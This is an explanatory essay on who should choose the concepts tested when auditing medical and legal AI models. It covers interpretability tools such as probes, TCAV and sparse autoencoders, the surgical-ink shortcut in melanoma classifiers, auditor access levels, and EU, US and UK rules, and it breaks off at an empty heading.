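# Who should choose the concepts audited inside deployed medical and legal AI models

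## What a concept audit is and why someone must choose the concepts

A concept audit tests whether an AI model has learned to represent certain concepts internally, and whether its output depends on them. A concept here is any property a person can name, such as "ink on the skin" or "the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement". Models may also compute with properties people have no word for, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks. Hospitals and courts now use AI models to help make decisions about patients and defendants, and no audit can test every property such a model might depend on, so someone has to choose which concepts to test and in what order.

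A case from dermatology shows why the list of concepts matters. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet ink before removing it, and the ink appears in photographs. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles, 107 benign and 23 cancerous, with and without ink. Specificity, the share of benign moles that the classifier correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. The usual summary score is the AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It fell only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.922.

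The researchers suspected that melanomas in the training images had been marked with ink more often than benign moles. A cue like this, which predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, is called a shortcut. When they cropped the photographs down to the mole, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than for the unmarked pictures, so something else around the mole may also have misled the network.

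A concept audit would have found the ink only if "skin marking" had been on its list, or if the auditor had used a method that can find unlisted concepts. The 7-point checklist dermatologists use to score moles would not have helped, because all seven points describe the lesion itself.

### The tools

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. For every word or word fragment, a language model produces a list of activations at each layer, often thousands of numbers long. The numbers are unlabeled, and a single one can respond to several unrelated things, so an auditor needs a way to find the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept.

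The simplest is a linear probe, a small classifier that the auditor trains to detect one concept. It computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from examples with and without the concept, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The audited model does not change. If the probe ranks new examples well, the concept is readable from that layer.

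Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used the same kind of classifier to measure how a prediction would move if the activations moved towards a concept. They called the method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter to a "zebra" prediction, the auditor gathers pictures of striped things and some random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, and takes the unit vector v perpendicular to the dividing boundary, pointing towards "striped". For each zebra picture x, the directional derivative

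S(x) = ∇g(a(x)) · v

gives the rate at which the zebra score g rises as the activations shift slightly along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a nudge towards stripes would raise the zebra score in nine pictures out of ten. It counts signs only, so a tiny effect weighs as much as a large one. Any random pile of pictures also yields a vector, which is why Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

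Probes and TCAV need a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations. It is a second network, whose encoder turns the activations a into a much longer list z and whose decoder rebuilds an approximation â from z. Training minimises, on average over many inputs,

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖a − â‖² is the reconstruction error. The penalty ‖z‖₁ sums the absolute values of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each input is then represented as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Features have no names at first, so a person or another model labels each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. An SAE might have revealed the ink without anyone looking for it, if a feature for ink had formed and someone had recognised it.

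In a counterfactual edit, the auditor changes one aspect of the input and compares the outputs, as in the ink experiment, where the edit was made with a pen. In a legal text the edit can be one sentence, but images are harder to change in only one respect. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained an image generator with a separate control for each of the seven checklist structures. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score in all 15 classifiers that they had trained on one large dataset. According to a separate network that scored the generated images, pigmentation rose by 3.2 standard deviations, but another structure, the blue-whitish veil, rose by 7.2. The change in melanoma score is therefore a response to everything the control changes, which may not match the control's name.

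A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions, so its designers must choose the concepts before training. Barez and colleagues note that such a model cannot discover a concept its designers left out, and that it loses accuracy when the missing concept matters. The model also still needs an audit. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) describes concept leakage, in which a concept's score carries hidden information about the final answer, so that a score labeled "lesion", for example, encodes more than lesions.

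### Readable and relied on

A hypothetical model scores a patient's risk as 3a₁ + 0a₂, where the activation a₁ tracks kidney function and the activation a₂ tracks whether the patient needed an interpreter. A probe can read both concepts perfectly, but changing a₂ doesn't change the score, so the model doesn't rely on it. If the score were 3a₁ + 2a₂, the probe would give exactly the same result, but needing an interpreter would affect a patient's risk score, which would be a problem for the hospital.

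Real networks show the same gap. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a removal test, in which researchers erase a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in language models that sorted hospital discharge summaries into 17 disease groups. In one model, the disease group was about equally readable at nearly every depth, but pushing the activations along the direction for a disease group produced a swing in the model's behaviour of 0.283 at the most responsive depths and only 0.022 at others.

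*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that separates true from false statements. Removing sparse autoencoder features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing as many random features flipped 1%.

A concept can seem "readable" even when a probe detects only the wording that goes with it. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) trained probes for 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret disputes, and every probe reached an AUC of at least 0.998 on new passages. A classifier that used only words and word pairs also came close to perfect, so the probes may have picked up the wording rather than the legal idea.

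A model should rely on some concepts, such as pigmentation when it classifies melanoma. Measuring activations can't determine whether a concept is proper evidence or a forbidden ground, because that is a question for medicine or law.

### What access an audit needs, and who has it

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it is quick and cheap. It can establish that a model relies on a feature by editing that feature and checking whether the output changes, as it did with the ink. But some edits are impossible. No one can rescan a patient's chest as a member of another race, yet scans can reveal race to a model. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from chest CT scans with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96. An auditor who has the model's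 activations can look for the direction that encodes race, remove it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Behavioural tests are also easier to game. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. But Barez and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which tools for reading activations were no better than transcripts alone for predicting how a model would behave on changed inputs. An auditor probably has to justify the extra effort of examining a model's internals separately for each concept.

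Casper and colleagues sort access into four levels. The last column of the table below draws mainly on *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which lists the access each kind of auditor typically has.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Behavioural tests, including counterfactual edits | Users, outside researchers, civil society |
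| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities or activations | Linear probes, if it includes activations | Trusted third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | All activations and weights, and the ability to change them | TCAV, sparse autoencoders, removal tests | The developer's own teams, some regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a shortcut to its source | The developer; outsiders rarely |

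The table overstates the access outsiders usually have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, finds that third parties often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. Models with openly published weights are the exception, because anyone can download them and read their activations. This is why so much of the published research is on open models, although a hospital may be running a closed one.

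Developers resist giving auditors deeper access to their models because it can expose trade secrets and private data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what auditors lose without that access by training small networks to act as auditors with different amounts of access, data and compute. For estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, more queries and a larger auditor network helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, internal access was decisive. The researchers audited only small classifiers they had trained themselves, so the exact trade-off for a commercial medical product is unknown. But the access an audit needs depends on what it tests, so whoever chooses the concepts also decides how much access to ask the developer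 for.

### Why nobody can test everything

Most of these tools need labelled examples of each concept. Kim and colleagues needed as few as 30 pictures for some visual concepts. Zhang and Ashley's corpus has between 217 and 324 passages for each legal factor. Language models wrote and labelled those passages, but people had to check a sample of 220 against the legal definitions. Even an important concept goes untested if nobody has gathered examples of it.

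With sparse autoencoders, someone still has to do this work, but at the end of the process. In Zhang and Ashley's study, each dictionary covered one layer of one model and held between 16,384 and 65,536 features. At five minutes of expert time per feature, labeling the largest would take about 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years. Auditing more concepts also produces more false alarms. At the customary 5% significance threshold, an audit of 1,000 concepts that a model doesn't use would flag about 50, and a stricter threshold misses real but weak effects.

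Wu and colleagues, who automated more than most, extracted 376,194 distinct observations from radiology reports and used them to inspect classifiers that predict 221 diagnoses from CT scans. One phrase about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 of the diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. Software produced that ranking, but it took clinical knowledge to see that calcified arteries are poor evidence of depression, and somebody had to decide to examine the top of the ranking.

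### The systems and the parties

The question arises for several kinds of deployed systems. Diagnostic classifiers turn a scan or a photograph into a score. Clinical language models assign billing codes, answer questions about patient files and advise on inpatient care. Legal research and drafting tools use language models to find cases, compare their facts and write documents. The worry with these legal tools is that a party's name or a turn of phrase might influence the output when only legally relevant facts should.

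Courts also use decision support tools, such as COMPAS, which estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Reading activations is an option only if such a tool is a neural network. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how the news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others, and the developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. Each side had evidence for its chosen criterion. A concept list can lead to the same kind of dispute, because a developer and a defendant may both run sound tests and disagree about which tests matter.

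Several parties could claim the right to choose the concepts. Clinicians know how ink gets onto skin, and lawyers know which facts a court may not weigh. Developers have the activations and the training images, and could have counted how many melanoma pictures showed ink, but they also have a product to sell. EU law separates the provider, which develops or markets an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys a classifier is a deployer and may see only the outputs. Regulators can demand evidence. Independent auditors have the methods and some distance from the seller, but often only the access the seller grants. The affected people are the patients, defendants and litigants about whom someone uses a model's output. They live with the result and seldom see any other part of the system.

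## What explainability law and official guidance require, and of whom

Almost no law or official guidance in force or scheduled in the EU, the US or the UK specifies a concept that anyone must look for inside a medical or legal AI model. A few rules, mostly American, specify characteristics such as race, sex and age, but they require someone to declare these as inputs or to compare results between groups. Following these rules would not have uncovered the surgical ink, because the classifier's only input was a photograph and ink is not a patient characteristic. For medical products, the choice of concepts is therefore left mostly to the company that makes the model, while for the tools that law firms buy, it isn't clearly assigned to anyone.

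### What the EU AI Act will require of developers

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product-safety laws in Annex I and needs certification by an outside body. Most diagnostic software qualifies this way, through EU medical device law. The second is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as helping a judge apply the law.

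According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a provider must give deployers, such as hospitals, instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. Ink on the skin would count as a known circumstance once somebody had found that it affected accuracy. A regulator could also argue that it was foreseeable, since surgeons routinely mark moles. But a provider that never thought of ink wouldn't list it, and Article 13 doesn't require providers to search for anything in particular. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so if the system has no such ability, the provider may not have to mention it.

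Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the person overseeing it can interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and overrule it. A doctor can do this better if they know what the model responds to, but the article lets the provider decide what to show.

The most detailed duty is in Annex IV, which lists what a provider must put in the technical file it prepares for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the file must cover what the system is designed to optimise, the "relevance of the different parameters", potentially discriminatory impacts, and accuracy for particular groups. The annex doesn't define "parameters". In a risk score built from blood pressure and cholesterol, the word could mean those measurements, and a provider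 can state how much each one counts. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels and the trained parameters are weights, often millions of them, and no single pixel or weight represents ink or pigmentation. A provider could include a concept audit under this heading if the evidence is stable enough, but the provider would still choose the concepts.

The entries on discrimination point to a more definite list, because EU law names the grounds on which it forbids discrimination, including sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. Testing a model for these concepts usually requires data about people's ethnicity or health, which data protection law restricts. Providers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on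 AI, extends this permission to deployers. A hospital may therefore now be able to assemble the labelled examples it needs to probe a classifier for ethnicity, though the extension does not require it to do so.

The same regulation changed the rules for products built on another company's model. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and authorities will be able to fine firms that don't. A provider could use that agreement to ask for activations, although the article doesn't mention them.

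### When the duties start, and who will enforce them

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Its preamble cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national oversight. Those standards might eventually specify which properties providers should test, but for now that guidance is also missing.

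A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 melanoma classifier without ever receiving the instructions that Article 13 requires.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, under a plan that forms part of the technical file. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, must write a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies such as courts must complete before they use most Annex III systems. Officials could name specific concepts in the template or the questionnaire. The Act doesn't require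 this, but including a concept in a template that every provider must fill in would probably do more to spread its use than anything now in the Act.

The AI Office also gained the power to order a company to give access to its system and to appoint independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. They exclude medical devices, other Annex I products and AI used in the administration of justice, which national authorities supervise. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national authorities, so they could at least find out which concepts a provider tested.

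### What a patient or litigant can ask for in Europe

Under Article 86, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, someone whose health, safety or fundamental rights suffer from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A court could perhaps comply by saying that software had selected similar precedents and that the judge had followed two of them, without finding out whether the software had also responded to the litigant's name.

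The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure. Most medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, so the right doesn't cover them. It applies to a few uses in healthcare, such as emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for a public service. The European Commission gives the example of software that public authorities use to check who is eligible for a mammogram and invite them. A woman whom that software wrongly excluded could ask for an explanation, but she would have no right to one under Article 86 if a different model misread her mammogram.

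Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus didn't postpone the chapter that contains it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the Article 86 right before then.

Whether the Act's justice entry covers a legal tool depends heavily on who uses it. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 61*, the entry covers systems that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to facts. It extends to bodies that settle disputes out of court. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, includes in the entry tools that draft judgments and tools that read the facts of a case and pick out relevant precedents for the judge. It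 excludes keyword searches and software that transcribes hearings or builds a timeline from the evidence.

All these examples concern courts. A law firm that uses a model to compare its client's trade-secret dispute with earlier cases isn't a judicial authority and isn't acting for one. The same model could therefore be high-risk when a court buys it but fall outside the entry when a law firm does. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, but the wording is hard to read as covering a firm's own tools.

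An older right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that seriously affect them and rest solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that the credit assessor might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. An assessor that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court,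 which then weighs the competing interests.

The Court suggested, in effect, a counterfactual edit to the customer's own record. This is the most concrete test in any of the European rules, and a concept audit could supply the answer. But the assessor still chooses which entries to vary, and a property the model has inferred may not appear in the record.

Few medical or legal decisions fall under the GDPR right, because a doctor or a judge normally makes the final decision. The Court extended the right's reach in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 86 has no "solely automated" condition, so it is more useful where a person stays involved. A legal opinion on the site of AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC, the European consumer organisation,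 argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. If courts accept that reading, deployers will need to know what their models rely on, and will have to get that information from providers.

### US medicine

American law gives some developers a reason to explain their software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance on these conditions revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends a plain-language account of the software's inputs, its logic and the evidence behind it.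 A developer that explains enough can avoid device regulation, and it writes the explanation itself. Another condition excludes software that analyses medical images, so the melanoma classifier would be a device however well its maker explained it.

Explainability law and guidance generally do not specify which concepts to audit. The clearest exception is a certification rule for health-record software, which the federal health department's health-IT office issued at the end of 2023. Since January 2025, developers of certified software who supply a predictive tool have had to give users a fact sheet of 31 "source attributes" about the tool. They must state whether its inputs include race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances or health status assessments. In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the fact-sheet requirement,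 so a hospital that relies on it should check whether the repeal has become final.

A federal civil-rights rule puts a similar duty on hospitals. Since May 2025, healthcare organisations that take federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as input variables, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Few rules require the user of a tool to do this checking.

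Both rules specify concepts, but they cover only the model's inputs. The fact sheet for a model that reads chest scans can truthfully list race as "not used" because nobody entered the patient's race. But the model may detect race from the scan itself, as in the work that Wu and colleagues describe, and a list of inputs can't show whether a diagnosis depends on race.

For medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper that raises questions, in August 2026. The agency's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither guidance nor policy, and the paper leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. It wouldn't cover a conventional image classifier, and it would cover very few current devices. MedTech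 Dive reported that none on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes one that the agency cleared in December 2025, with a fixed protocol behind the conversation.

The paper grades risk by what the software does and how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The software's function ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks as low risk and advice on adjusting an insulin dose as high risk, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it count as less directive.

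A product's place on the grid would determine how much evidence its maker needs. The FDA compares the process to how medicine assesses doctors, through a standard examination, then observation in increasingly realistic settings, then continued checks in practice. The examination has ten elements, including whether the device recognises an emergency, keeps within its intended use, calculates doses correctly and gives the same answer when a question is reworded. One element covers performance across subgroups, such as those that differ in demographics, dialect, accent or literacy level. After the examination, a maker might test the device on old cases, run it silently alongside real care, or conduct a full clinical study.

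These are all behavioural tests of the finished product rather than the model underneath. That is sensible for a regulator that wants to know whether a device is safe in use, but a maker could pass every element without anyone examining the model's activations. The subgroup element could show that a device gives worse advice to people with a certain accent, but not which cue caused the difference or whether the same cue also affects patients outside that group.

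According to Innolitics, the FDA is considering shared benchmarks instead of separate tests for each company, and wants graders to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. Shared benchmarks would take part of the choice away from manufacturers, who otherwise select the elements that suit their product's use and risk.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift (gradual changes in the data or results). Innolitics, whose clients would save money under this trade, argues strongly for it because a study before launch covers only one version on one population. Clinician review is much better suited than the other two methods to finding an unlisted concept. Repeated tests would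 leave out the same concepts as before, and drift statistics can show that something has changed but not what. A clinician reading real cases might notice, for example, that the false alarms all have ink in them.

Many of these devices will run on a model that another company built. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency, including training data sources, known failures in healthcare and results by subgroup. Device makers could refer to the file with permission, but the agency would keep it confidential. The FDA might then know more about the model than the company selling the device, and much more than the hospital using it.

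The law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. It notes that after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, policy developed through individual approvals, and formal guidance followed years later. If that happens again, the tests that device makers propose in the first successful applications may become the model for later applications.

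*GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments on the paper. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients were among the commenters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to consider healthcare providers' experience with the tools.

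Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing clinicians are lobbying for technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The groups have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but they are right that the makers have the model and the data. However, being able to run a test is different from knowing which tests matter, and clinicians who leave the whole evaluation to the maker give up their say in which tests are run as well as the running of them.

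### UK medicine

British regulators have gone further in asking who needs which explanation. In March 2025 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, held a workshop with participants from the health service, industry, universities and regulators. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme for studying regulatory problems on real products. The MHRA's report on it, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, isn't formal policy.

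The workshop concluded that different groups need different explanations. Developers need to find and fix faults, and regulators need evidence about the model's overall behaviour. Clinicians want to know whether a particular suggestion fits accepted practice. Patients mostly want to understand how a decision about their health was reached. The participants recommended that the MHRA consider separate criteria for each group, and suggested a standard template for manufacturers' statements explaining their products.

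The report draws on a technical standard, BS/AAMI 34971, which defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand, with a weight for each factor where possible. In the report's example, the factors are a model's named inputs: body mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure. For an image or a page of notes, someone first has to decide what the factors are, and the standard's definition of "important" doesn't help with a factor that nobody has thought to measure. If a manufacturer can't fully explain an opaque system, the standard lets it justify the gap and add other safeguards.

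Some participants wanted disclosure of what a model leaves out as well as what it uses. They discussed OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments based on patient records. A record may omit a patient's home circumstances or preferences, which a doctor would learn by talking to them. One proposal was to give patients a diary that would feed into the discussion of their treatment. This proposal is one of the few in official material that could let a patient add to the information a system uses, though it concerns the system's inputs and not its audit.

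In September 2026 a government-backed commission published its proposals for replacing the present framework. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) describes public dialogues, large surveys and a call for evidence, in which people asked for clear accountability and assurance that someone would act on their concerns. The recommendations cover regulation across a product's life, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency, but they don't yet oblige a manufacturer to explain or test anything.

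### Lawyers and courts

The rules for lawyers concern the lawyer's conduct. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, which is advisory but influential with the state bodies that discipline lawyers. Under the opinion, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, protect clients' confidences, and check the output as carefully as the task requires. The lawyer must also tell the client about using the tool in some circumstances, such as when its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

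Checking the output will catch an invented precedent but is much less likely to catch a tool that rates claims slightly lower when the claimant has a foreign-sounding name, because each memo may look reasonable by itself. Finding that pattern takes many paired cases or access to the model. The opinion doesn't require lawyers to become experts in the technology, and it places no duty on the company that sold the tool.

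Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025, holds them personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. It doesn't generally require them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so a litigant might never learn that a model had played a part. In California, Rule 10.430 requires every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it. The policy must require staff to take reasonable steps to verify the output, and must forbid unlawful discrimination on grounds such as race, gender and disability. The rule doesn't require a court to test whether its software responds to those grounds.

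Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would cover machine-generated output that a party offers without an expert witness. The judge could admit the output only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method reliably applied. Under the normal timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027. If it takes effect, an opposing party could name an irrelevant property and argue that a model is unreliable because it depends on that property. Opposing parties, who have the most reason to find such properties, would then choose the concepts to test, though only one lawsuit at a time and only where somebody can pay for the testing.

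Criminal defendants have had less success. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. The developer treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how it weighed the factors. He also objected that the score took account of his sex. The state's supreme court rejected both arguments. The court held that a judge may consider the score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence, and accepted the use of sex because this made the predictions more accurate.

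The *Loomis* court required each score to carry a written warning that the method is secret, that no study had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some research suggested it rated minority offenders as higher-risk too often. The warning gives judges reason to be careful but no way to check whether the concerns apply to the defendant before them. *Loomis* also shows why a list of concepts needs to include reasons, since the defendant considered sex an improper factor and the court considered it a useful one.

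### The duties side by side

Bank supervisors have long separated the people who build a model from those who must challenge it. In the table below, the party that makes or uses the system usually also decides what to explain.

| Duty and status | Who owes it | To whom | Concepts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13: instructions (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider | Deployer | None; accuracy for groups, when appropriate |
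| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight (same dates) | Provider, through the design | Person overseeing the system | None |
| AI Act, Annex IV: technical file (same dates) | Provider | Authorities and notified bodies | None; "discriminatory impacts" in general |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation (formally since August 2026) | Deployer | Affected person | None |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (in force) | Whoever controls the data | Person concerned | None; the personal data used |
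| US clinical decision support test (in force) | Developer, to avoid device regulation | Clinician | None |
| US source attributes (repeal proposed December 2025) | Developer of certified health-record software | Users, such as hospitals | Nine kinds of patient data, as inputs |
| US civil-rights rule (since May 2025) | Healthcare organisation | Patients, indirectly | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability, as inputs |
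| FDA discussion paper (not binding) | Device maker | FDA | Subgroups such as dialect and literacy, for performance tests |
| MHRA workshop report (not policy) | Manufacturer | Regulators, clinicians, patients | None |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 (advisory) | Lawyer | Client and court | None |
| California Rule 10.430 (in force) | Courts that allow generative AI | Court staff and the public | Protected traits, as forbidden grounds |
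| Proposed Rule 707 (not in force) | Party offering the output | Judge | None |
| *State v. Loomis* warning (Wisconsin) | Author of the pre-sentence report | Sentencing judge | Minority status, as a general caution |

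## How model-risk guidance divides the work

Bank supervisors have the most developed official account of who should check a model. Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on these models.

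The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attributes model risk mainly to fundamental errors in a model and to people misusing it or misunderstanding its limits. The surgical ink problem could fit either cause. The melanoma classifier had probably learned a bad cue, but a clinic that knew about this could have avoided the problem by cropping its photographs.

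### Developers, validators and owners

Under SR 11-7, developers state what the model is for, justify its design, assess the data and test the result. The documentation must be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what its limits are.

Validators check the model. They are generally staff who neither built nor use it and have no stake in whether it passes. Senior management and the board are responsible for the risk. The board decides how much model risk the bank will tolerate, and senior managers make sure that someone deals with known weaknesses, for example by adjusting the output or restricting the model's use. Internal auditors assess whether the whole arrangement works.

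Validation has three parts. Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, including the evidence for its methods and variables. They monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have made it unreliable. They also compare the model's outputs with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year.

A concept list belongs mainly under conceptual soundness. A traditional credit model already has a list of variables, such as income and missed payments, and a validator can ask the developer to defend each one. For a neural network that reads photographs, somebody has to write the list first. SR 11-7 doesn't cover that situation, but when developers do validation work themselves, it does require an independent party to review the work critically and carry out additional checks. By the same principle, a developer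 could draft the concept list for its own model as long as an independent reviewer could add to it.

### Effective challenge

Supervisors call good checking "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The Federal Reserve says it depends on competence, incentives and influence. All three also matter in choosing which concepts to audit.

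A reviewer in a bank mainly needs skill with models. Choosing concepts also takes knowledge of the setting where people use the model. A statistician who can train a probe for ink may not know that surgeons mark moles with ink, and a dermatologist who knows this may not know how to test for it. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, so a group probably has to do the review.

A developer that finds its model relies on a shortcut may have to collect new images, retrain the model and delay a sale, which gives it a reason to leave concepts that might expose a shortcut off the audit list. It can do this without faking anything, because an audit limited to the dermatologists' checklist would look thorough. A bad result could also hurt a hospital that has already paid for the product, or an outside auditor who hopes the developer will rehire them.

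A good list of concepts changes nothing unless the people who choose it have influence. The researchers who measured the effect of ink could publish their results, but publication doesn't oblige a manufacturer to retrain its classifier or a clinic to crop its photographs. In a concept audit, influence has to include the power to add a concept to the list and enough access to the model to test it. Patients and defendants have a strong incentive to find a model's faults, but SR 11-7 doesn't give the people scored by a model any role in challenging it.

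### What changed in April 2026

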